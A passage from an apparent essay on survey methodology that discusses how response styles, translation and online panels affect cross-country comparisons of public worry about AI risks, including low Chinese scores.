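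Comparisons within a country need weaker assumptions. *What Societies Are Polarized About* points out that comparing a country's graduates with its school-leavers only requires a question to work similarly for two groups that answered the same questionnaire. Similarly, if Britons rate cyberattacks as more worrying than loss of control, a habit of avoiding the ends of the scale affects both ratings and mostly cancels out. Researchers can then check whether people in other countries rank the two risks in the same order.

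A mistranslated item can still change the ranking of risks. Unemployment ranked last of the four AI risks in Germany but second in Britain, and the stronger wording of the German item is a likely reason.

Repeating a question over time can also help, because a constant bias does not affect the change. If Japanese people always choose the middle more than Americans do, a rise in the share of worried people in Japan is still informative. But the pollster has to keep the wording, panel and method the same, and response styles can change. In one of the experiments that Harzing describes, people who had learned more about a subject gave more extreme answers to some questions about it. As people learn about AI, more of them may say "very worried" simply because they are surer of their views.

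Large gaps between countries are most convincing when surveys with different weaknesses all find them. Such agreement is hard to get, since *What Societies Are Polarized About* reports that major survey programmes often disagree about the same countries. China's low scores come closest. In the military AI survey, China's average for losing control over our lives was half a point below that of the next lowest country, and China also ranked low in the Melbourne and GlobeScan surveys.

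Acquiescence can't explain the low Chinese score, because it would have raised the score. But the Melbourne and military AI surveys both reached Chinese people through online panels, whose members are better educated than the population. Some members may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. Chinese people on such panels therefore probably report less worry about AI than panel members in other countries, but how the rest of China feels is much less certain.
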